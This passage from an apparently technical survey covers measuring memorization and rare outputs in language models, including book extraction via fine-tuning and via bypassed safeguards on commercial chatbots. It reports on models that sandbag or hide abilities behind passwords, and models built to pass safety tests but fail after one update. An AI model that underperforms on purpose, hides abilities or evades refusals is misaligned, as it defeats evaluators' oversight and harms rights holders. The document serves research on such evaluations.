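Prompts that make a rare output common can also change what the output looks like. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and picked out those with simple rare features, such as a profane word. They then had a language model write system prompts meant to bring out the same features, and compared the responses produced with those prompts to the ones they had picked out.

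The system prompts produced the features cheaply, but the responses were very unlike those the model had produced without them. In one comparison, the average gap in log-probability was about 25. Fine-tuning a model on real examples gave a gap of only 3 to 4, but cost about 200 times as much. With natural logarithms, a gap of 25 is a factor of about 70 billion in probability. An evaluator who sees a behavior only under an investigator's prompt therefore learns little about the form it would take without that prompt.

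### Making a search count as evidence

The safest way to keep the target text out of the prompt is to search without using it. An evaluator can write the prompts before seeing the text, or optimize them for something else, such as a cooperative reply. The evaluator can also split the text in half, search for a prompt that produces the first half, and check whether the model continues with the second. The search never uses the second half, so it cannot have fitted the prompt to that half.

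If the evaluator chooses the best prompt from a list written in advance, they can correct for that choice by dividing the prompt's success rate by the number of prompts on the list. Suppose the best of 20 prompts produces the text 1% of the time. If the evaluator drew a prompt at random from the list instead of choosing the best one, the model would produce the text at least 1% ÷ 20, or 0.05%, of the time.

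Under the same correction, an optimized prompt provides almost no evidence. There are about 10⁶³ possible 14-token prompts for Llama 2, and the search could have returned any of them. Dividing the probability of a 17-token text by 10⁶³ leaves an average of about 0.02% per token, and almost any grammatical sentence would have a higher average with no prompt. The correction is too harsh, because no search comes close to trying every possible prompt.

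Running the same search on unseen texts, as controls, gives a fairer standard. Each control must get the same number of steps, restarts and permitted prompts as the target text, and its score is the best the search achieves. If the search can force out any text, it will raise the controls' scores too, and the conformal test will not support a claim of memorization.

These controls take a lot of computing time. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that one search on a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters takes between a few minutes and about ten hours on a single graphics processor. Searches take longest when the text needs a long prompt, as unseen texts usually do. At ten hours each, the 99 controls needed for a false-positive rate of 1% would take about 41 days on one processor.

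Evaluators should also report every search they ran, including failures, abandoned settings and searches for other texts, because a reader who sees only the successful prompt cannot correct for the number of attempts. If each independent search has a 1% chance of falsely succeeding on an unseen text, 100 searches have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

The winning prompt then needs to be tested on new responses, because the responses used to choose it overstate how well it works. Suppose that 100 prompts each produce the text 5% of the time and that the evaluator draws 16 responses from each. The highest-scoring prompt will almost certainly show at least three successes, an apparent rate of 19% or more. Xun and colleagues avoid this by choosing among prompts with 16 responses each and then drawing 1,024 new responses to measure the winner's success rate.

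If the weights are open and the text is known, teacher forcing gives the probability of the text under the best prompt found, without sampling error. The evaluator should still generate the text with that prompt, using the decoding rule named in the claim. Cooper and colleagues had 11 prompts that passed a teacher-forced check but failed to generate the text.

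## Using fine-tuning to reveal what the weights hold

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike the methods so far, which change only the prompt or the decoding rule. A developer or customer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task. If the model then produces a long text that appears neither in those examples nor in the prompt, it must have stored the text during its earlier training.

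The method is most useful with chat models, because training a model to answer questions can hide memorized text without removing it. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to undo part of that training. The altered model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Uncovering a text or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new things, so a model that produces a text after fine-tuning may not have held it before. The two models described earlier were equally unlikely to produce a certain 50-token text, one because of its opening token alone and the other because it gave every token only 75%. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the opening token to nearly 100%, the first model can produce the whole text about 61% of the time. For the second model to do the same, fine-tuning would have to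 raise all 50 tokens to about 99%, which would mean teaching it much of the text rather than uncovering a text that was already there, as in the first model.

With open weights, an evaluator can check which of these happened by scoring the text with teacher forcing before and after the fine-tuning and comparing the token probabilities. Without the weights, the evaluator has to rely on controls:

- Keep the target text out of the fine-tuning examples, along with quotations, paraphrases and near-copies. This prevents the examples from supplying the text directly.
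- Run the same fine-tuning and the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. If matches become more common there too, the fine-tuning has taught a general skill, such as imitating an author's style.
- Apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never trained on the target text. This is harder to arrange for large commercial models, whose training data is usually secret.

The useful quantity is then a difference between two increases:

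evidence of storage = (increase on the suspected text) − (increase on similar unseen text)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 7% to 49% on old novels, and from 7% to 25% on novels published after its training. The model couldn't have stored the newer novels during that training, so their 18-point increase must have another cause. Only the other 24 points of the 42-point increase on old novels are evidence that the model had stored them.

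### Eighty-one books from plot summaries

The best-known use of fine-tuning to reveal memorized books is also the most disputed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. (A different Liu led the deletion experiments described earlier.) They worked as follows:

1. Divide each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. Have GPT-4o summarize each excerpt in about half as many words, keeping the order of events.
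2. Fine-tune the model to turn summaries back into the original excerpts, using other books than the one under test.
3. Give the fine-tuned model the summaries of the test book, along with the author's name and the length wanted. Draw 100 outputs for each summary.
4. Compare the outputs with the book.

For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, they came only from books by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other authors.

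Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the books. After training on Murakami, it wrote 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in a single output, and 462 of *Twilight*. DeepSeek, trained on Joan Didion's other books, wrote 406 words of *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because it was reciting a named book, so its results probably understate what its weights hold.

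Liu and colleagues also report coverage, which pools every run of five or more words that the outputs share with the book. Coverage averaged 7.4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Across the three fine-tuned models, it averaged 35.2% for books tested after same-author training and 48.5% for books tested after training on Murakami.

The claim that models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book comes from the best cases, such as GPT-4o's 91.9% of *Coraline* and 85.9% of *Twilight*. The average was higher after training on Murakami, but the two groups contain different test books, so this does not show that Murakami's books work better as training material. Many of the test books in the Murakami group are bestsellers, and coverage tended to be higher for more popular books.

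The choice of author made little difference. In five further tests, Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors, and coverage changed by only about 3% on average. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain books gave comparable results. It is unlikely that training on books by so many different authors would each time teach a model the wording of the same unrelated books.

They then fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories, using as many examples as in their largest Murakami set. The table compares the results for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The span figures count only matches with the excerpt that the prompt described.

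| Model | Fine-tuning material | Coverage (%) | Longest span in one output (words) | Spans over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 6.3 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3 | 425 | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2 | 64 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8 | 326 | 589 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3 | 90 | 11 |
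| DeepSeek V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6 | 244 | 142 |

Liu and colleagues describe the synthetic-story results as "near-zero extraction" and conclude that training a model to expand summaries is not enough to extract the books. Their description fits GPT-4o's long spans, but not the results from the other two models. A 64-word or 90-word match is long enough to count as extraction, so even fine-tuning on synthetic stories revealed some of the novel.

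GPT-4o's coverage tripled after training on synthetic stories, but its longest span stayed at 18 words. Coverage can therefore rise a lot without any sign that the model is reproducing longer passages.

### The dispute over coverage

Cooper published the critique of these coverage figures in September 2026, after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study. Cooper accepts the long spans, so the dispute is about coincidental short matches and about wording that the summaries may supply.

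A five-word match may contain fewer than five words, because the program splits text at punctuation and counts "don't" as two words. Cooper also found 24 combinations of book and model where coverage was between 20% and 51% but no span was longer than 20 words. In one of them, GPT-4o covered 47.2% of John Grisham's *The Client*, and its longest span was 20 words.

Cooper illustrates the problem with the summaries using an invented example. Suppose a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide one night to go down to the marsh. A capable model could write those eight words just by following the summary. The program would count them as memorized, because it removes only runs of five or more words that also appear in the summary, and this sentence contains none.

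The released code makes this more likely for GPT-4o by instructing it to use every sentence of the summary in order and omit no detail. With 100 outputs per summary, the model has many chances to arrive at the original wording.

The synthetic stories do not rule out this explanation. They change what the model is fine-tuned on, but the model may still have seen the test book in its earlier training. Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on real novels could make a model better at turning a detailed summary into prose like a real book's. Coverage might then be higher after training on Murakami than after training on synthetic stories, even for a novel the model had never seen. Cooper also points out that it is inconsistent to treat 19.4% as near zero in a control but as evidence in the main results that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

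The current version of the study does not mention the critique, but two of its analyses are relevant to these objections. In one, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with the fine-tuned models' outputs for three unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, so roughly a ninth of a book can count as covered by coincidence. The averages of 35.2% and 48.5% are well above that. But the prompts in this control described other books and could not leak the wording of the book being scored, so the control does not measure the effect of the summaries.

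The other analysis tests whether summaries that share more with the original excerpt lead to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of overlap had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the long spans, but much weaker evidence about coverage, which can consist largely of short matches. A correlation also would not show help that all summaries give about equally, and the average summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt.

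The three models reproduced largely the same parts of the same books, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries for all three in the same way, so wording that leaked from the books into the summaries, as well as predictable phrases, would also tend to make their results agree.

Cooper thinks the coverage claims are seriously overstated at best and mostly wrong at worst, but does not claim to know how much of the coverage is false. The most informative test would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. *Sunrise on the Reaping* came out in 2025, so it could serve as a control for *The Hunger Games* with a 2024 release of GPT-4o. The current version of the study breaks coverage down by span length, and the share from long spans is much safer to cite than the total.

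### Why the long spans are convincing

A 460-word span is about 613 tokens long. Suppose a model that had never seen the passage gave each correct token a 90% probability, far better than Llama 3.1 70B did on any passage of Dan Brown's new novel. Its chance of producing the whole span would be about 10⁻²⁸, and would still be negligible over the study's roughly two million attempts per model.

The summaries cannot plausibly account for the difference, since on average they contain only about a fifth of the content words in the excerpt. A fine-tuned model also often reproduces a passage other than the one it was asked for, and a summary of one scene could hardly supply the exact wording of another. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of all spans longer than 20 words came from a passage other than the one requested. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt.

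The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both its base model and its chat model. The base model covered up to 92.0% of a book, with passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chat model, and fine-tuning raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage is a flawed measure here too, but its flaws don't affect the evidence from passages as long as 2,680 words. The base model could reproduce such passages before any fine-tuning on summaries, so in this case there is little doubt that the text was already in the weights.

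It is less certain which sources the models learned the text from. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the 50 longest spans from each book. About 90% of the spans over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. The models could therefore have learned many of the long spans from web pages, although 80 of the 81 books also appear in well-known pirated collections.

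We also can't infer from a long span how often a model will produce it, because these spans are the best results from 100 attempts at each of many excerpts. If a span appears in one of 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Picking the most impressive span makes even that estimate too high, so its probability needs to be estimated again from new outputs, as with the best prompt from a search.

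### Models that hide an ability on purpose

Nobody outside the company that built a model knows for certain which text from real books it holds. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model that hides something they know is there and testing whether fine-tuning recovers it. So far, they have mostly done this with abilities, such as solving a type of problem, rather than with specific texts.

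In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers trained password-locked models, which performed well on a task when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality solutions was often enough to recover the full ability without the password.

Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even when they had different passwords. This is the closest parallel to the Murakami results, where training on one author brought out text by others. An evaluator may therefore be able to fine-tune a model on harmless tasks and check whether it starts to produce hazardous text, without showing it any hazardous material.

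Recovery was less reliable when the model had no good solutions to learn from. Evaluators who could only grade the model's answers could still use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. This often worked, but if a model almost never produces a right answer, there is little to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may also fail when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples.

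The UK AI Security Institute made the task more adversarial in 2025. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, a behavior known as sandbagging. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Tests based only on outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly.

Fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities much more reliably than prompting did. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an evaluator who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have misclassified some of them. One demonstration may teach a model what kind of answer the test requires, even if it cannot teach the underlying skill.

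It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed or taught an ability than a long text. A 460-word passage contains far too much detail for a model to learn it from examples that don't include it. But a higher test score could come from a hidden ability, a better understanding of the task or some real learning, and only a comparison with similar models that lack the hidden ability can show which.

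Fine-tuning that recovers planted abilities may not recover everything else a model might hold. Researchers created the locks by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning may undo them especially easily. The training material also matters. An evaluator who had fine-tuned GPT-4o only on synthetic stories would have found no sign that it could write 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

### What carries over to the unmodified model

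Fine-tuning can show that the original model had stored a text in its weights, but the generation probability is that of the fine-tuned model, which counts as a new model version in a testable claim. When the unmodified GPT-4o received the same detailed summaries, it produced no long copies, and its coverage was below the 11.1% that fine-tuned models reached on unrelated books. A person using the ordinary model to expand a plot summary would probably never see the text that fine-tuning brought out, though another kind of prompt might still reveal it.

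Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show how different a model and its modified version can be. They trained models, including Llama 3.2 3B, to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but fail them after a single update on ordinary instruction data. The updated models answered harmful requests and leaked information they had supposedly forgotten. Some of that information concerned invented authors, so the models could hardly have learned it from ordinary instructions, and it must have been in the weights when they passed the tests.

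These models were built to fail, so they are not evidence that ordinary models are this fragile. But they do show that a model's outputs can be clean before an update and bad afterwards without either test being wrong. A developer who releases a model's weights, or lets customers fine-tune it, therefore needs to test modified versions as well as the original.

Fine-tuning is an impractical way to read a novel, but that has no bearing on whether the text is in the weights. Cooper estimates that the outputs in the Whack-a-Mole study contain more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. A user would also need a copy of the book to write the summaries, pick out the matching fragments and put them in order.

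A customer who fine-tunes a model without trying to extract copied text may still get it. Liu and colleagues chose a task that a company might use to build a writing assistant, and their models sometimes reproduced passages that the prompt had not described. How often this would happen in ordinary use depends on what users write, and the study's prompts, which were detailed summaries of existing novels, are a poor sample of that.

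## Testing a deployed system from its outputs

The companies behind the most widely used models keep the weights private. An outsider can send a prompt and read the reply but usually can't see token probabilities, so the evaluator can't use teacher forcing and has to count successes among real outputs. Providers charge for those outputs, limit how many a customer can request, and decide which decoding settings customers can change. Anyone who downloads Llama's weights can run beam search, for example, but the public interfaces of commercial chatbots don't offer it.

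The evaluator is also testing whatever the provider has added around the model. The provider may put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's text. It may screen requests before the model receives them and check replies before the user sees them. It can change any of this without telling anyone, so a test that worked in August may fail in December even if the weights are the same.

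### Blocked text and absent text

If a deployed system does not produce a text, the model may not have memorized it, or something may have stopped it from coming out. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran into several kinds of failure when they tested four commercial systems:

- Refusals. The system declines the request, which reveals almost nothing about what the weights hold. Refusals can also be inconsistent. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one.
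- Empty replies. As in the Whack-a-Mole study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned no text, only a link to documentation about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material, probably because a filter had stopped it.
- Technical errors. Grok 3's servers sometimes returned an error message, which ended the run early.
- Fluent text that differs from the original. This is the best evidence of the four that the model does not know the passage, but it is still weak. After reproducing part of *1984*, Grok 3 declined to go on and offered to continue the story in a way that respected the source. Anyone who read only such a continuation might conclude that the model had forgotten the book.

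A public-domain book can help distinguish between these explanations, since a copyright filter should not block it. Ahmed and colleagues extracted at most 448 consecutive near-verbatim words of *Frankenstein* from Gemini, compared with 9,070 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which is still in copyright. A copyright filter is therefore unlikely to explain the poor result on *Frankenstein*.

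### Asking for a book piece by piece

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. The procedure had two steps:

1. Split the opening sentence or two of the book into a short prefix and a hidden remainder. Give the system the prefix and ask it to continue the text exactly. Go on only if the reply contains an unbroken run of words that covers at least 60% of the remainder.
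2. Ask the system to continue, again and again, without supplying any more of the book. Stop when it refuses, writes something like "THE END", returns an error or reaches the limit on requests.

Gemini and Grok complied with the first step as asked, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards first for Claude and GPT-4.1. They also tuned the settings for each of the four systems, partly to keep output filters from intervening, so an ordinary user with default settings might not get the same results from Gemini and Grok.

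### Near-verbatim recall

An output as long as a novel needs a different matching rule from a 50-token passage. The model may copy a page, drift into its own prose and then return to the book. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to count the copied page without also counting the short phrases that any two novels share. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, works like this:

1. Find the longest run of words that the output and the book share. Repeat the search in the text before it and the text after it, so that all the matching blocks are in the same order in both.
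2. Join neighboring blocks if at most two words separate them. Discard any block shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them. Discard any block shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the length of the book:

   near-verbatim recall = matching words in blocks of at least 100 words ÷ words in the book

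(Blocks also join only if the gaps between them are about equally long in the output and in the book.)

Suppose an output copies 60 words of a book, changes the next five and copies another 50. Step 2 keeps both blocks and step 3 joins them, so the passage counts as 110 words. If the output had copied only the first 60 words, the passage would count as zero.

Near-verbatim recall counts a match only if it falls within a long passage and in the right order. Scattered five-word matches therefore can't add up to a high score, as they can with the coverage measure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Near-verbatim recall instead undercounts copying, because it misses copied text that is out of order or too broken up to join into a long passage.

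The measure excludes scenes that use a novel's characters and events but not its wording. GPT-4.1 wrote such scenes when it attempted *A Game of Thrones*, and its recall was exactly zero.

### What the four systems produced

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last two columns cover only the second step.

| System | Safeguards bypassed first? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
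|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts to extract books in copyright recovered 10% or less, and all four systems failed at the first step with Courtney Milan's novel *The Duchess War*. Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

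GPT-4.1's 4.0% comes entirely from the first chapter, after which the system refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues then ran a version of the test that started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests. It recovered more text, so the refusal had hidden some of what the model had memorized. This version also gave the model more of the book, one sentence for each chapter, so its results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

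As a negative control, the researchers used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every system failed at the first step, as expected, so the control did not test how often long continuations of an unseen book would produce false matches in the second step. Blocks of several thousand words could not match by coincidence anyway. The control matters more for blocks barely over 100 words, though even these are more than twice as long as the usual minimum for claiming extraction.

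These figures don't give a generation probability, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly report the run that recovered the most text. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on *Harry Potter*, found that recall varied widely, and used the best combination for every book. Measuring the success rate would require new runs with fixed settings. At the price in the table, 100 runs of *Harry Potter* on Claude would cost about $12,000. For the same reasons, Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four systems by these results.

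All four are 2025 models, tested from mid-August to mid-September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. We therefore can't infer from the percentages what the same companies' newer models would do. The fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues appeared in March 2026, but it also tested older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

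Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses to produce long verbatim excerpts when asked directly. Ahmed and colleagues got three quarters of a novel from it by asking for one piece after another. Both findings can be right because the requests and settings differed.

### How many logged conversations are enough

The provider's records of what users typed and what the system replied are another kind of evidence. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs, and the two sides later disputed how many of these records to examine.

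The records covered six months and numbered in the hundreds of millions. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample and barred it from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative. The parties still had to settle the sample's size. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million.

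Both sides worked with a 95% confidence level and Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of the records involved requests for lyrics. They disagreed about precision. The calculations by Anthropic's data scientist, Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, follow the standard formula

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

where n is the sample size, p is the expected rate and E is the relative margin of error. With p = 0.00006 and E = 25%, n is 1,024,365. With the publishers' margin of 5%, it is about 25.6 million, slightly more than they asked for, perhaps because they corrected for the finite number of records.

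The *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) set the sample at 5 million, with a margin of about 11.3%. Experts from both sides had accepted any margin between 10% and 25% as valid. The judge also struck out the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin, because one of its citations had a title and authors that Claude had invented.

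A sample large enough to detect an event may be far too small to measure its rate. The last column of this table gives the lowest rate at which an event has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in n samples, which is about 3/n.

| Sample | Expected lyric requests at 0.006% | Relative margin | Rarest event likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic's offer) | 60 | 25% | 1 in 330,000 |
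| 5 million (ordered) | 300 | 11.3% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 24.5 million (publishers' request) | 1,470 | 5% | 1 in 8.2 million |

The margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant records in the sample, so halving the margin takes four times as many relevant records.

The publishers argued that 1 million records would miss rarer events that mattered to their case, such as one of Anthropic's founders using Claude to look for lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of infringement on a massive scale but were now treating requests for lyrics as extremely rare. Both arguments are partly right, because requests for lyrics in general can be common enough to measure while requests for any one song are not. If the 300 expected requests were spread evenly over the 499 songs, a given song would have only a 45% chance of appearing in the sample.

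The court also required half of the sample to come from the 27 days up to the filing of the lawsuit and half from the five months afterwards. This makes the two periods easier to compare, but each half is expected to contain only 150 lyric requests, which gives a margin of 16%. The raw average over all 5 million records also counts the two periods equally, so to get the average over the six months, an analyst would have to weight each period's rate by the number of conversations in that period.

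### Whose prompts are in the logs

The publishers' investigators had been testing Claude too, and their prompts could be in the same logs. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over 4,659 records of their own prompts and outputs. If all of these fell within the six months and there were 500 million records in total, a simple random sample of 5 million would include about 47 of them, alongside some 300 requests for lyrics. A noticeable share of the apparent demand for lyrics could therefore come from the publishers themselves.

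The court therefore ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the sample, and how many of those did and did not produce lyrics. The parties also disagreed over roughly 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by searching for the songs' titles and words. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers objected that these records were not a random sample and that figures from them could be misleading. Anthropic wanted the counts anyway, because it could not judge the publishers' successes without the "denominator", the number of attempts they had made.

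A keyword search is a good way to find examples, but dividing the number of successes by 15,000 would give a rate only among conversations that already mentioned the songs. Successes are also hard to interpret without the failures. Lemley and Cooper note that, for many works, there might be hundreds of non-verbatim outputs for each verbatim 50-token extraction.

The judge ordered the counts for the 15,000 records in November 2025, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). A broader ruling in December, quoted in a later post on the blog, required the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs, "negative as well as positive", from the tests their investigators ran after the lawsuit began.

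The parties still dispute where the prompts came from. Anthropic argues in a 2026 motion, summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue. According to PayAuthors, the court heard arguments on the publishers' motion on October 21, 2026, and had not ruled by October 24.

### Why logs measure use and not capability

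If no user asks for a passage, it will probably never appear in a log of the system's outputs, even if the model would recite it on request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* once its safeguards were bypassed, but a log of ordinary conversations might not contain a single page of it. The log's contents also depend on the filters in use at the time. If the provider later removes a filter or releases a new model, the rate at which a passage appeared in the old log no longer applies.

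Logs can also leave out the conversations that matter most. In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the court suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their chats. Under a proposed order before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), OpenAI would check for this by drawing 5 million records from all chats and another 5 million from chats that users had neither deleted nor marked as temporary, using the formula from the Anthropic case. It would then count how often terms such as "paywall" and the newspapers' names occurred in each sample. A clear difference would show that logs without the deleted and temporary chats were biased.

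The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the logs exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. A sample of that size would probably contain any event that occurs in at least one of every 6.7 million logged chats, but it provides no evidence about the excluded chats.

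A keyword search can complement a random sample by finding rare cases, while the sample is used to estimate rates. In July 2026, a judge in litigation over song lyrics told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million randomly selected records, plus any others from a certain period that contain relevant terms (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026).

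### What to record

Nobody can rerun a test on a system that the provider has changed or withdrawn, so the evaluator's records may be the only way for others to check the result. In the lyrics case, Anthropic asked the publishers for the account, system prompt, temperature, date and time behind each of their prompts. The court found the request too broad as a legal demand, but it is a good start for an evaluator's own records. A fuller list would be:

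- The exact version of the model, and whether the evaluator used the developer interface or the consumer app. Ahmed and colleagues give dated version names for Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had only general names, which makes it harder to tell later which version they tested.
- The date and time of every request.
- All the settings, including the limit on reply length, and any system prompt the evaluator supplied.
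- Every attempt, including refusals, empty replies, server errors and trial runs for choosing the settings.
- Whether the evaluator bypassed any safeguards.
- The raw outputs, the reference copy of the text and the code that compared them.

With the raw outputs, someone else can apply a different matching rule, for example to look for copied passages that near-verbatim recall doesn't count because they are out of order. Evaluators can't always publish these outputs. Ahmed and colleagues released full comparisons only for Claude's versions of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, two books in the public domain. For copyrighted or hazardous text, an evaluator can keep the outputs secure and let an independent reviewer inspect them.

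## Estimating a rare kind of output from one prompt

Often the exact wording of the target text is unknown. For example, a developer may want to know how likely a model is to answer a certain request with harmful instructions, whatever the wording. The target is then a class of texts, and a judge, usually another language model, checks whether an output belongs to it. Teacher forcing can compute the probability of any one text in the class, but nobody can list every text in it.

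Models that reason before they answer raise a similar problem, even when the target is a single known text. The text's probability is a sum over everything the model might write in its reasoning:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over all possible reasoning of P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

An evaluator can sample several chains of reasoning, use teacher forcing to compute the answer's probability after each one, and average those probabilities. This works well if most chains give the answer a similar probability. But suppose one chain in 10,000 leads to the answer half the time and the others never do. The answer has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and an evaluator who samples 1,000 chains has about a 90% chance of estimating zero.

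For some classes of text, you can estimate how likely a model is to produce them without sampling an example. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* for outputs that contain a given token. At each position in an output, they record the probability that the token comes next, whether or not the model picks it, and they add up these probabilities until the token first appears. If the probability is one in a billion at each of 50 positions, a single output gives the right total of 50 in a billion, even though the token never appears in it. This doesn't work for harmfulness, because a judge has to see the finished text to decide whether it is harmful.

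Direct sampling always works in principle, but measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million outputs. The methods below are meant to give the same answer from far fewer outputs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Researchers usually make this second model, called the proposal distribution, by altering the original so that it produces the target more often.

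Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge accepts y as a member of the class and 0 if it doesn't. The rate we want is

rate = sum over all y of p(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

rate = sum over all y of q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)] × h(y)

The second line is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, so the evaluator can estimate it as follows:

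1. Draw N outputs from the proposal.
2. Have the judge mark each one as a hit or a miss.
3. For each hit, compute p(y) and q(y) with teacher forcing and divide the first by the second. The result is the hit's importance weight, which has nothing to do with the numerical weights inside the network.
4. Add up the importance weights and divide by N.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the proposal produces a hit one time in five. A hit is then 20,000 times as common in the proposal as in the original, so the average importance weight of a hit is 1/20,000. The evaluator can expect about 200 hits among 1,000 outputs. Their importance weights add up to 200 ÷ 20,000, or 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000.

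If all the hits have the same importance weight, this estimate has a standard error of about 6%. Direct sampling would need 25 million outputs to reach the same standard error. An evaluator who drew 1,000 outputs from the original model would have a 99% chance of seeing no hits.

The method gives the right answer on average only if the proposal can produce every hit that the original model can. It also requires token probabilities from both models, so most outsiders can't use it to test a commercial system.

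### Precise estimates that are wrong

Importance weights are rarely equal. Each is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the original model gives every token 1.05 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the importance weight reaches about 130 after 100 tokens. The problem is worse for reasoning models, because the product must also include every token of the reasoning.

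The effective sample size measures how much the unevenness costs:

effective sample size = (sum of the importance weights)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

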